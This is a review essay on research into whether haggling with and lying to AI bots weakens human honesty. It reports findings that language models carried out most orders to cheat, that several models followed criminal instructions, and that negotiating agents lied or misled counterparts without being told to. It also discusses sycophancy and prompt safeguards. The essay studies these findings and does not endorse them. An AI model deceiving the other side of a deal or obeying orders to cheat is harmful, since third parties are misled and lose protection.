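The difference in how the agents responded was much larger. Human agents earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted, yet they carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the orders to cheat as much as possible. The language models carried out about 95 percent of them in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. The gap remained in both tasks when agents received instructions meant for the other kind of agent, so differences in wording did not cause it.

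When people delegate to other people, then, the agent's conscience protects the other party. A sales assistant whose boss tells them to invent a rival's price may refuse. Replacing the assistant with an obedient machine removes that protection, even if the boss is as honest as before. Köbis and colleagues add that cheap agents will make delegation more common, which would increase the number of dishonest acts even if the share of dishonest orders stayed the same.

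They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 12 of 16 models followed criminal instructions at least half the time when told to protect a company's profits. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. But a model that refuses to help with a serious crime may still tell smaller lies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out 98 percent of the orders to cheat fully on die rolls. In *PieArena* (2026), which has models negotiate with each other, GPT-5.2 had a lie rate of about 34 percent. Rates ranged from about 11 percent for Grok 4 to 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

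Agents may also mislead without being told to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain over cheap groceries and household goods. Another model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest). Agents that knew both sides' reservation prices averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which mostly meant misleading the other side without plainly lying. The ratings covered what agents said about their own limits, which human bargainers also bluff about, so they don't show that these agents would invent a rival's offer. The misleading agents also got less than half of the gains from the deal.

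### Safeguards

Köbis and colleagues tried adding three messages to the language models' instructions. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's instructions.

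The prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only safeguard that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from mostly complying with requests to cheat, while GPT-4 mostly refused under all six safeguards. Models complied less often in the tax task, where the weaker messages also worked fairly well at the end of the user's instructions, except with Llama.

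Rahwan points out that a user who wants to cheat will not add a line forbidding it. A company could add the line automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to anticipate each form of cheating. That seems easier to do for a shopping assistant than for a general chatbot, because the lies told in haggling are fairly predictable. A developer could forbid the assistant to invent rival offers, other buyers or damage to a parcel, though these experiments did not test such a list.

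### What people accept from a model acting for someone

Other people may not accept an excuse that satisfies the principal. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports a survey that asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate certain choices were when a person made them and when a language model made them for a person. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

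The British participants judged eleven ways of dividing 10 pounds in the dictator game, in which one side decides and the other has no say. They considered an even split the most appropriate whether a person or a model made the decision. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that favored the person the model was acting for. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, so some of the objection may be to leaving the decision to a model at all.

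The American participants judged the ultimatum game, in which one side makes an offer and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. They thought refusing a stingy offer was about as acceptable whether it came from a model or a person. Refusing a generous offer was more acceptable when it came from a model, perhaps because such an offer was unfair to the person the model represented. They did not object to a model refusing offers on someone's behalf.

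These games measure fairness, not honesty. If people judge lies the same way, a seller who discovers that a buyer's agent made up a rival offer will be no more forgiving than if the buyer had done it in person. Delegation would then ease the buyer's conscience but do little to protect the buyer's reputation once the lie came out.

### One-off tasks and real bargains

The die-roll and tax tasks leave out much of what might deter a real bargainer from dishonesty. Participants had no future dealings to protect and faced no legal risk. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks had no social component and that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

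As with promises to AI partners, a company with regular suppliers should be more reluctant to have its agent lie than a one-time buyer, because it expects to deal with them again. The chat logs would also preserve any lie. But those logs would be clearer evidence against someone who ordered a lie than against someone who asked for a good price, so the threat of liability could even lead people to give vaguer orders.

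Vague orders are also less suspect in bargaining than in the dice task. The honest total for the dice was fixed at 35, so the only way to increase profit was to report false numbers. An agent told to get the best price can hold out, compare shops or ask for free delivery without lying. The figure of 84 to 88 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how many users would want their agents to lie.

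Many people may prefer not to delegate. After trying the tasks themselves and writing instructions for agents, 74 percent of participants in both the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated agreed, but the preference was strongest among honest participants. If people acted on this preference, those who still delegated would be somewhat less honest than average.

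However, reporting ten die rolls takes little more effort than telling a machine how to report them. Haggling takes longer, and an agent may be better at it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and others in which more than 200 people preferred an adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an agent negotiated for them. People may give up some of that control as it becomes more obvious that keeping it gets them worse results.

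Köbis and colleagues recommend that systems always let people do the task themselves, or even make that the default. Consulting the user while an agent negotiates may not be enough to prevent dishonesty. When Pan and colleagues gave agents a user to consult, the share of negotiations with misconduct toward the other side rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. Most of the misconduct was false statements about the state of the talks. The share was 3.7 percent even when the user answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you".

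## Whether conduct toward machines carries over to people

According to the third premise, a year of making up competing offers while haggling with bots would make a shopper more likely to lie to a neighbor about a used car they are selling. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests anything like this. Researchers have measured how people treat each other just after dealing with an AI, and in several experiments people became less cooperative or judged others more harshly. How far these results apply to lying depends on why behavior carries over.

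### Why practice on machines might matter

People tend to repeat what has worked before, even in settings where it no longer works. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, produced this effect in a Harvard laboratory using prisoner's dilemmas. In some sessions, games lasted eight rounds on average, long enough for retaliation to make betrayal unprofitable. In other sessions, most games ended after one round, so betrayal was profitable. Players mostly cooperated in the long games and betrayed each other in the short ones.

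Everyone then played several one-time games, in which being nice could not be rewarded later. When dividing 100 units with someone who had no say, people who had played the long games gave away an average of 22.7 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for those who had played the short ones. Only 96 people took part, in six sessions, but an online version with 237 Americans gave a similar result, with averages of 27.4 percent after long games and 16.5 percent after short ones. The recipients in the online version had not played the earlier games, so participants were not simply repaying people who had treated them well or badly.

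Buying one mattress from a bot resembles the short games. If lying works in such purchases, habit should make people more willing to lie elsewhere, mainly when they answer without thinking. In the Harvard experiment, the earlier games had much less effect on participants who solved three trick puzzles. Peysakhovich and Rand treat solving the puzzles as a sign that a person tends to override their first impulse. A seller is likely to think before answering a question about a car's accident history, so habit may affect small lies more than serious ones.

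According to self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes and standards partly from what they have done. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to conversations with AI. A shopper who often lies for discounts might conclude that they are someone who lies when it benefits them. But this should happen only if the shopper thinks of the claims as lies, rather than as no worse than typing a false birthday into a website.

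Lying may also become less unpleasant with practice. Engelmann and Fehr (2016), in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, discuss an experiment by Garrett and others in which participants in a brain scanner saw a better picture of a jar of pennies than their partner did and advised the partner on how much money it held. When overstating the amount earned participants more, their overstatements grew over 60 trials. The overstatements did not grow when they would cost participants money, nor did lies that benefited only the partner in a second experiment. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, also responded less and less to lies of the same size. The more its response dropped from one trial to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow.

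This effect may not be reliable. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone said that the brain results needed replication in a larger sample. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* describes an experiment in which dishonesty tended, if anything, to decline with repetition. One suggested reason is that participants, who earned money on every correct trial, may have grown used to the reward as well as to the lying.

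Participants in the jar experiment also believed they were lying to a person, and their lies grew toward that same person in the same task. Lying to a bot may not cause much discomfort. If people expect to feel little guilt about cheating machines, as Kim and colleagues found in their scenario studies, then practice has little discomfort to reduce. Dulling should then be strongest among people who start out feeling bad about lying to bots.

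Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, propose that because people feel less empathy toward a bot than toward a person, they may carry that lower concern into their next encounter. If so, even honest haggling with a bot would make people treat others slightly worse, and persuading them to stop lying to bots would not prevent this.

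### Why it might not

Many people follow different rules in different settings, as poker players do, and a shopper may see haggling with bots as a game with its own rules. If so, lying to bots would not affect honesty toward people.

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that conduct toward a machine is more likely to carry over to people when the machine seems to have a mind like a person's, because people then draw on the same mental habits that they use with each other. This could create a dilemma for companies deciding how human to make their bots seem. In some scenario studies, people behaved better toward bots that seemed more human, but the lies they still told such bots might carry over more easily than lies told to something like a vending machine.

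Children sometimes speak to people the way they speak to voice assistants. Guingrich and Graziano cite a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. The children often used the same loud, aggressive commands with friends and family. One parent said that a son had started shouting because "he thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." But all the families had an assistant, so the study can't show how much the children would have shouted without one.

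Lying to a machine could even make people more honest with each other, if they feel guilty about it and try to make amends. This should be rare if few people feel guilty about lying to bots. Guingrich and Graziano discuss another way in which bad conduct toward an AI might improve conduct toward people, which they call relief. Someone who has shouted at a chatbot may have less anger left for their family. Lying for a discount seems less likely to use up a desire to lie, since the next discount is just as attractive.

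### Norm leakage

Gu and colleagues call the broader worry norm leakage, which they define as the carry-over of communication habits from exchanges with AI into how people talk to and judge each other. A chatbot answers a blunt command as readily as a polite request, so users may stop being polite to it and then forget to be polite to people too. Gu and colleagues think that sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, makes norm leakage more likely. Users who rarely meet resistance from a capable assistant may come to find it frustrating in a human.

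Norm leakage, the idea that conduct toward machines carries over to people, is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it has gaps. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments, so nobody knows how long the effects last or how large they are in ordinary life. A four-week study linked heavier chatbot use with less socializing, but it had no group that went without AI. Some people may practice patience with a chatbot, and others may be blunt only with machines, especially if they have close relationships to protect. Messaging apps already encourage brevity, which makes it harder to blame AI for a decline in courtesy.

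The hypothesis that conduct toward machines carries over to people concerns politeness, patience and reciprocity more than honesty, and it only partly fits haggling. A bot that negotiates to protect a company's prices gives in to users less than a flattering assistant does. But if the bot accepts a made-up price from a competitor without question, where a salesperson might look doubtful, it rewards the lie much as an assistant rewards a curt command.

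### Cooperation after playing with a bot

Harrell and Traeger ran the largest of these experiments, in which 4,171 American adults made more than 83,000 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. Each participant first played ten rounds with a partner whom the researchers described as either a robot or another participant. In both cases the partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat (cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous move). Everyone then played ten rounds with a new partner, who in nearly all cases really was another participant.

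Since the supposed humans and the bots ran the same programs, any difference between the two groups of participants must have come from what they believed about their partner. Those who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the person they met next. In Harrell and Traeger's first study, with 2,053 people, the odds ratio was 0.48, meaning that the bot group's odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were 0.48 times the other group's.

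As an illustration, someone who would cooperate 60 percent of the time after playing a supposed human has odds of cooperating of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With an odds ratio of 0.48, their odds after playing a bot would be 1.5 × 0.48 = 0.72, a chance of 0.72 / 1.72, or about 42 percent. The odds are roughly halved, while the chance falls by 18 percentage points. The ratio describes the change for a given individual, and the average for a varied group would move somewhat less.

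The first study probably exaggerated the effect. It paired people who had just played bots only with each other, so each one's reluctance to cooperate could discourage the other. They were also more likely to suspect that their new partner was not a real person. In the second study, with 2,118 people, Harrell and Traeger matched participants regardless of whether they had played a bot. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the odds ratio was 0.74, which would lower a 60 percent chance of cooperating to about 53 percent. This is the better estimate for someone who meets an ordinary stranger just after dealing with a bot.

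The first partner's strategy also mattered. The table gives each odds ratio for later cooperation with a person, followed by the probability that would result if the chance of cooperation were otherwise 60 percent.

| First partner | Compared with | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot | A supposed human | 0.48 (42%) | 0.74 (53%) |
| Played tit for tat | Chose at random | 3.11 (82%) | 1.93 (74%) |
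| Always cooperated | Chose at random | 1.86 (74%) | 1.60 (71%) |
| Always defected | Chose at random | Similar at first, lower from round 3 | Similar at first, lower from round 4 |

A good strategy helped about as much when a bot used it as when a supposed human did, so we can combine the two effects by multiplying their odds ratios. People who first played a tit-for-tat bot had odds of cooperating with a new partner about 1.5 times as high in the first study (0.48 × 3.11) and 1.4 times as high in the second (0.74 × 1.93) as people who first played a supposed human choosing at random. A well-behaved bot can therefore leave people more cooperative than an erratic human does, although a well-behaved human is better still. In the second study, the benefit of tit for tat had faded by the fifth round with the new partner.

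A haggling bot that followed the same principle might accept a customer's claims until one turned out to be false, and then stop giving that customer discounts. No one knows whether this would make customers more honest with other people.

Harrell and Traeger's evidence for the empathy mechanism is mixed. In the second study, they measured empathy after telling participants who their first partner would be. People who expected a bot reported less empathy, and those who reported less later cooperated less with the human. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy accounted for roughly a third of the effect. The researchers did not vary empathy experimentally, so even this third may partly reflect differences between kinder and less kind people.

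The analysis also adjusted for how much each person had cooperated in the first ten rounds, but this adjustment is unlikely to have created the result. People generally cooperated less with bots, so someone who cooperated half of the time with a bot was presumably naturally more cooperative than someone who did the same with a supposed human. The person who had played with the bot should therefore have cooperated more with the next partner, but cooperated less.

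The experiment provides little evidence about honesty, because the players exchanged no messages and had no opportunity to lie. It also had no group that played the human partner without playing someone else first, so playing a bot may have lowered cooperation, or playing ten rounds with a supposed human may have raised it. This ambiguity hardly matters when a shop replaces its sales staff with a bot, because customers switch from bargaining with people to bargaining with a bot. But many online shops had fixed prices before they had haggling bots, so the right comparison for their customers is with no bargaining at all.

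### Judging and punishing people afterward

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, recruited 1,261 people for two experiments on a more sociable task. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner to invent a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always OpenAI's GPT-4, but half of the participants believed it was a person called Alex. They then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", which had supposedly come from another participant, Taylor.

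People who knew they had worked with an AI gave Taylor slightly lower ratings, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations (*d* = 0.24). If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had worked with "Alex" would give the higher rating about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the partner's label made no difference.

In their conversations, participants had been more demanding toward the AI than toward Alex and had treated it more like a tool, but they had been about equally polite to both. A separate group of 946 people found the captions from both conditions equally funny, so the harsher ratings did not arise because the AI group had produced better captions and found Taylor's disappointing by comparison. Participants who had worked with the AI were also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

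Tey and colleagues' second experiment has some bearing on honesty. Participants rated the caption twice, once for Taylor to see and once for the researchers only. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations in the ratings Taylor would see and 0.21 in the private ones, so people apparently thought less of the caption and were not just more willing to hurt Taylor's feelings. A gap only in the ratings for Taylor might have meant that people told fewer white lies after working with an AI, which would be a gain in honesty.

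In the four experiments in *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), participants first received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a person. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a player who had treated others unfairly. In all four experiments, participants were less likely to punish that player if an AI, rather than a person, had treated them unfairly first.

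| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair person | Punished after an unfair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| A year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% |
| A year after its release | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| Real rewards in the second game | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% |

The later experiments added a fair player who gained when the participant punished the unfair one, which is probably why punishment was so much more common. The last experiment is the most convincing because it was the largest, its choices had real consequences, and it began with unfairness involving time rather than money. Zhang and colleagues found that participants blamed the AI less than the person, which reduced their wish to punish unfairness afterward.

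Alternatively, an unfair person may have made participants angry and eager to punish, while the unfair AI left them much as they were. Harrell and Traeger point out that the experiments did not include a fair or neutral AI for comparison. The link to honesty is also indirect. A rule against lying depends partly on people's willingness to object when someone breaks it, and customers treated unfairly by a bot may be less willing to object when they next meet a cheat.

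### Telling people how to treat the AI

Harrell and Traeger, Tey and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all varied what kind of partner participants thought they had, but the third premise is about the effect of people's own conduct toward a machine. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) came closer to testing this in *How Human Is AI?* by telling people how to behave.

Researchers recruited 200 Americans who supervised others at work and had them use ChatGPT to write a public statement about a dangerous toy and then discuss an ethical dilemma. When asking ChatGPT to improve its answers, each participant had to either praise it, express anger, stay neutral, or blame it and tell it to feel ashamed. Everyone then wrote an email to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. To catch people who used AI to write the email, the researchers hid an instruction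 in white text to include the word "oblivious." They removed the 19 replies that contained it and analyzed 151 emails.

Raters who did not know what each participant had been told to do scored the emails from 1 to 5. Emails by participants who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for those by participants who had praised it. The averages were also higher for hostility (2.08 compared with 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 compared with 1.61).

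These differences are fairly large, but they are all between blame and praise. Bernays and colleagues do not report that either group differed significantly from the neutral one, so praising ChatGPT may have made people kinder, rather than blaming it making them harsher. Participants may also have kept playing the same role, since they had just spent several minutes scolding or encouraging an assistant about one product failure before writing to a subordinate about another. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the experiment can't show whether scolding an AI has more or less effect than scolding a person.

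Carry-over from AI can also affect aspects of behavior other than kindness. In two randomized experiments, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found that exposure to AI changed the language people used with each other, what they paid attention to and how cohesive their teams were.

### The missing experiment

These experiments measured cooperation, judgment, punishment or tone, usually within minutes. None had people lie to an AI and then measured whether they lied more to a person, and the review by Gu and colleagues cites no experiment that did.

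Two studies described earlier come close to testing whether conduct toward machines carries over to people. In Zurich, people who had reported coin tosses on a form cheated more than expected when they later reported to a live experimenter, but the study had no comparison group that reported to a person first. Mell and colleagues found that people became more willing to have an agent deceive for them after facing a tough agent, though this was a stated preference, not actual lying.

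A direct test would have participants haggle over several products and then deal with someone new. Because some people may lie to everybody, researchers would have to decide at random whose lies pay. The experiment would need five groups:

- One group haggles with a bot that lowers its price when a customer claims to have a better offer, and has no way of checking.
- Another haggles with a bot that already knows all the rival prices, as participants learn at the start.
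- Two more groups haggle with people who follow the same two rules.
- The last group spends the same time on a task that involves no bargaining.

The bot that knows the prices should still make concessions, so that both bots charge about the same on average. Otherwise, participants might behave differently afterward because one bot had been tougher or had left them with less money. Peysakhovich and Rand took a similar precaution by adjusting the sums their players started with.

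In the second stage, participants would report ten private coin tosses to a new person over a live call, as in Zurich. They would then sell that person an item with a defect only the seller knew about. The coin tosses would allow comparison with earlier studies, and the sale would show whether any change extended to bargaining. A different research team should present this stage as an unrelated study so that participants do not guess the connection.

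The mechanisms predict different results.

| Mechanism | Predicted lying in the second stage |
|---|---|
| Habit, self-perception or dulled reaction | Higher after the bot that rewards lies than after the bot that knows the prices |
| Lowered empathy | Higher after either bot than after a person who follows the same rule |
| Separate rules for machines | The same after both bots as after no bargaining |
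| Making amends | Lower after the bot that rewards lies than after the bot that knows the prices |

The comparison between the two bots is the most important because only the reward for lying differs. Suppose 50 percent of participants lied to the bot that rewarded lying and 10 percent lied to the other, and the first group's cheating rate with the next person was 4 percentage points higher. Then only about 40 percent of the first group lied because lying was rewarded. If these people accounted for the whole increase, their own cheating rate rose by about 4 / 0.4 = 10 points. This calculation assumes that the bots affected later honesty only through the lies people told them. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, people felt watched by a bot that had access to the prices.

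The experiment would have to be large. With *n* people in each group and ten tosses per person, luck in the tosses alone gives the difference between two groups' cheating rates a standard error of √(2 / 10*n*). With the same threshold of 2.8 standard errors as for Jahan and Mell's experiment, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points requires:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / (10 × 0.05²) ≈ 630

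Five groups would require about 3,100 people, or somewhat more because people also differ in how much they lie. Harrell and Traeger recruited more than that across their two studies, so the number is realistic. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take only about 160 people per group, but an effect that large seems unlikely because it would more than double the cheating rate of about 7.5 percent among callers in the main Zurich experiment.

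A single session also poorly represents a year of haggling, so some participants should bargain every week for two or three months, using the same five groups. Even if lying to a bot in one session had no effect, a habit might still develop over many sessions.

The researchers should repeat the second stage about a month after the last haggling session. Doing the coin-toss task once may make people cheat more the next time, so ideally different people would take the immediate and delayed tests, though this would double the number of participants. If a difference appeared on the same day but vanished within a month, it would suggest a passing mood or a temporary drop in empathy. A lasting difference would be much stronger evidence that lying to machines had changed how honest people were with each other.

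## How an honesty norm could weaken across a society

People who have never haggled with a bot can still read online that other shoppers get discounts by lying to one. If they conclude that most people lie when it benefits them, and become less truthful with their neighbors as a result, the honesty norm has weakened even though they never lied to a bot themselves. This would happen faster if people who lie to bots also became more willing to lie to other people, but changed beliefs about others could be enough to weaken the norm.

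### What keeps a norm in place

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account of these beliefs. In her account, people follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it (the empirical expectation), expect others to think one ought to follow it (the normative expectation), and prefer to comply as long as both expectations hold. For example, a woman selling a used car may tell buyers about an old accident because she believes that sellers generally do so and that people would disapprove if she didn't. If she stops believing either of these things, she may keep quiet about the accident, even though her own opinion of lying hasn't changed.

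Social norms differ from moral ones in that people prefer to follow them only if others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points out that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but that few people would accept a similar excuse from a soldier who had murdered prisoners. Honesty seems to be a mixture of the two kinds of norm. Bicchieri counts truth-telling among the most general social norms, found in every group, yet some people think lying is wrong whatever others do. The norm can weaken more easily when more people's honesty depends on whether others are honest.

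These expectations may also be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. People make similar mistakes about lying. The outsiders who predicted the results of the Zurich coin tosses overestimated how much people would cheat.

### How seeing breaches changes expectations

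Seeing someone break a rule is direct evidence of what people do, so it should change the empirical expectation first. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied this with a deliberately pointless rule. Participants moved a circle across a screen while their money ran down, and the rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost them about half of the money, and going through on red harmed nobody.

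Some participants did the task while watching the recorded moves of up to six earlier participants. Among those who watched nobody, 77 percent obeyed the rule. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered obedience by about 8 percentage points. When participants watched six people who all broke the rule, 55 percent still obeyed it. Watching only obedient people made no significant difference. The bad examples still had some effect when participants later did the task alone again.

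The normative expectation can change next. In a separate test with 490 people, Gächter and colleagues found that seeing others break the rule made breaking it seem less inappropriate but didn't change how appropriate obeying it seemed. A shopper who learns that other customers make up competitors' prices might first think that lying to shops is common, and later that nobody minds it much.

Unlike the traffic light rule, real norms usually protect somebody. *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) examined the norm against taking money from charity. The participants were 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who played 20 rounds. In each round, the student and a charity of their choice started with 100 units each, and the student could give to the charity, take from it or do neither. Other students confirmed that taking was inappropriate,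 but more than 40 percent of participants took money in the first round.

Students who never saw anyone else's choices left the charity only 4.9 units worse off in later rounds than in the first. Those who saw what the others in their small group had done left it 21.9 units worse off. They took more after seeing others take, but did not give more after seeing others give. According to an earlier version of the paper, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2020), *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, the decline came mainly from people who had obeyed the norm at first and whose beliefs about it then changed.

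A third group of students also learned whether the others had correctly named the year when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. With this small sign of similarity, the decline was much smaller, and the charity was only 7.5 units worse off than in the first round. These students responded to good examples as well as bad ones. The researchers had no group that received equally trivial but meaningless information, so they can't be certain that similarity was responsible.

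People who read online about tricking a haggling bot are in a situation more like the second group's. The writer is usually a stranger, and customers who told the bot the truth have no story to post. Readers therefore see mostly bad examples, which are the ones people tend to follow.

Lying spreads in a similarly uneven way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Transmission of Honesty and Dishonesty*, Colzani, Michailidou and Santos-Pinto (2022) had pairs of people watch the same die roll and report it one after the other for money. Of those who saw their partner lie, 72.5 percent lied too, compared with 46 percent of those who saw their partner tell the truth. Part of this gap may exist because a high roll left both partners with less to gain from lying. But the researchers also asked participants beforehand what they expected their partner to do. Those who expected honesty and saw a lie overstated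 the roll by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.05 points for those who expected honesty and saw it. Participants who expected a lie and saw honesty did not become significantly more honest.

### A threshold model

A simple model with invented figures shows how such reactions could add up across a society. Suppose that 20 percent of people are always honest with other people and 10 percent never are. The remaining 70 percent are honest only if they believe that at least a certain share of the dealings around them are honest. This threshold varies from person to person, spread evenly from 20 to 80 percent.

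Let *H* be the share of dealings between people that are honest, and *P* the share of honest dealings that people perceive. When *P* is between 0.2 and 0.8, a fraction (*P* − 0.2) / 0.6 of the conditional people have reached their thresholds, so:

*H* = 0.2 + 0.7 × (*P* − 0.2) / 0.6

When *P* is 0.8 or more, all the conditional people are honest, and *H* is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. If people deal only with each other and judge correctly how honest those dealings are, *P* is also 0.9. This is above everyone's threshold, so honesty stays at 90 percent.

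Now let a share *s* of all dealings be with machines, and suppose that people are honest in half of these. If people judge the two kinds of dealing separately, what happens with machines has no effect on *P*, and honesty between people remains at 90 percent however large *s* becomes. If they pool the two, meaning that they form one impression of how honest people are from all dealings together, then:

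*P* = (1 − *s*)*H* + 0.5*s*

With *H* at 0.9, this comes to 0.9 − 0.4*s*, which stays at 0.8 or above as long as *s* is no more than 0.25. Beyond that point, the most demanding people stop being honest. Substituting the equation for *P* into the one for *H* and solving gives the level at which honesty settles:

*H* = (3.5*s* − 0.2) / (7*s* − 1)

| Share of dealings with machines | Perceived honesty if people pool | Honesty between people if they pool | Honesty between people if they judge separately |
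|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 69% | 77% | 90% |
| 40% | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | 56% | 62% | 90% |

The sharp drop between 25 and 30 percent comes from feedback. When machines reach 30 percent of dealings, perceived honesty at first falls only to 78 percent. That is too low for people with thresholds between 78 and 80 percent, who make up about 2.3 percent of the population. When they begin lying to other people, perceived honesty falls further, and the next most demanding people begin lying too. By the time this stops, honesty between people has fallen by almost 13 points, more than five times the initial loss.

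In both versions, people lie to machines equally often and have the same thresholds. The versions differ only in whether people treat a lie told to a machine as evidence about how people treat each other, and that difference determines whether the norm weakens.

Pooling can also be partial. If a dealing with a machine counts half as much as one with a person toward the overall impression, honesty between people starts to fall when machines make up 40 percent of dealings, rather than 25 percent. In general, if a machine dealing has weight *w* relative to a human one, the fall starts when the machine share of dealings is *s* = 1 / (1 + 3*w*).

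### How the invented figures compare with measured ones

People seem less sensitive to each other's behavior than the model assumes. Gächter and colleagues asked 159 participants whether they would obey a traffic-light rule if various shares of other people did. Twenty percent would always obey, 34 percent never would, and 31 percent would obey once enough others did. The remaining 15 percent gave answers with no consistent pattern. Average obedience rose from 28.5 percent when hardly anyone else obeyed to 56 percent when nearly everyone did, or roughly 3.4 points for every 10-point rise in obedience by others. In the model, the same rise adds almost 12 points. With the weaker response, feedback could increase an initial loss of honesty by about half at most, so honesty would decline gradually rather than sharply. People may respond differently to a rule against lying, which most presumably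 take more seriously than a pointless traffic-light rule.

The assumption that people are honest in only half of their dealings with machines is too pessimistic. In Zurich, people who used the online form reported about 77 percent of their losing tosses truthfully. If that figure replaced one half in the model and the other figures stayed the same, honesty between people would not start to fall until machines made up about 77 percent of dealings.

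But the model depends on people's beliefs about honesty, which are more pessimistic. The outsiders' average prediction for the recording in Zurich, 7.3 paying tosses out of ten, implies a cheating rate of 46 percent, or honesty of about 54 percent, close to the invented figure. If everyone believed this, the fall would start when machines made up about 28 percent of dealings. Publishing accurate figures on how often people lie to machines might protect the norm, since the true rate seems to be lower than people think.

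The model is also too optimistic about recovery. If machines disappeared from it, perceived honesty would rise and the norm would recover completely. But in the experiments, bad examples had more influence than good ones, so a weakened norm might not recover so easily.

### Whether people pool different kinds of dishonesty

People in countries where rule-breaking is common appear to be less honest even in settings that have little to do with government. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) combined figures on corruption, tax evasion and political fraud into an index of rule-breaking. They then had 2,568 students in 23 countries roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. A report of one to five earned that many units of money and a six earned nothing, so honest students would have earned 2.5 units on average.

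Students in countries with less rule-breaking claimed 3.17 units on average, and those in countries with more claimed 3.53. The second group exceeded the honest average by about 50% more than the first. The index of rule-breaking dated from at least eight years before the experiment, when most of the students were children, so their own conduct could hardly have affected it.

Claims were higher because fewer people were completely honest. The estimated share who lied as much as they could was unrelated to the index. In the countries with more rule-breaking, the average claim was about what it would be if everyone reported the better of their two rolls. If dishonesty toward machines spread in the same way, more people might shade the truth without more people cheating outright.

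We would expect this pattern if people used what they know about conduct in very different areas, such as taxes and elections, to decide how honest to be when reporting a die roll. However, countries also differ in their institutions, their wealth and what parents teach their children, any of which could affect both rule-breaking and honesty. The comparison therefore can't show that seeing dishonesty in one part of life causes it in another.

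*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) tested whether seeing someone break or follow one rule affects how people follow that rule and others. Participants in a Berlin laboratory first saw how an earlier participant had reported a die, either truthfully or falsely for money. They then did one of three tasks. Some reported the same die themselves. Others said which side of a screen showed more dots, when the wrong answer often paid more. The rest walked a figure past red lights, where the rule was to wait and waiting cost money. A separate group of 48 people rated the dots rule as closer to the die rule than the red-light rule was.

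| Task | Rule-breaking after seeing an honest report | Rule-breaking after seeing a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the die | 64% | 84% |
| Reporting the dots | 52% | 72% |
| Waiting at red lights | 55% | 61% |

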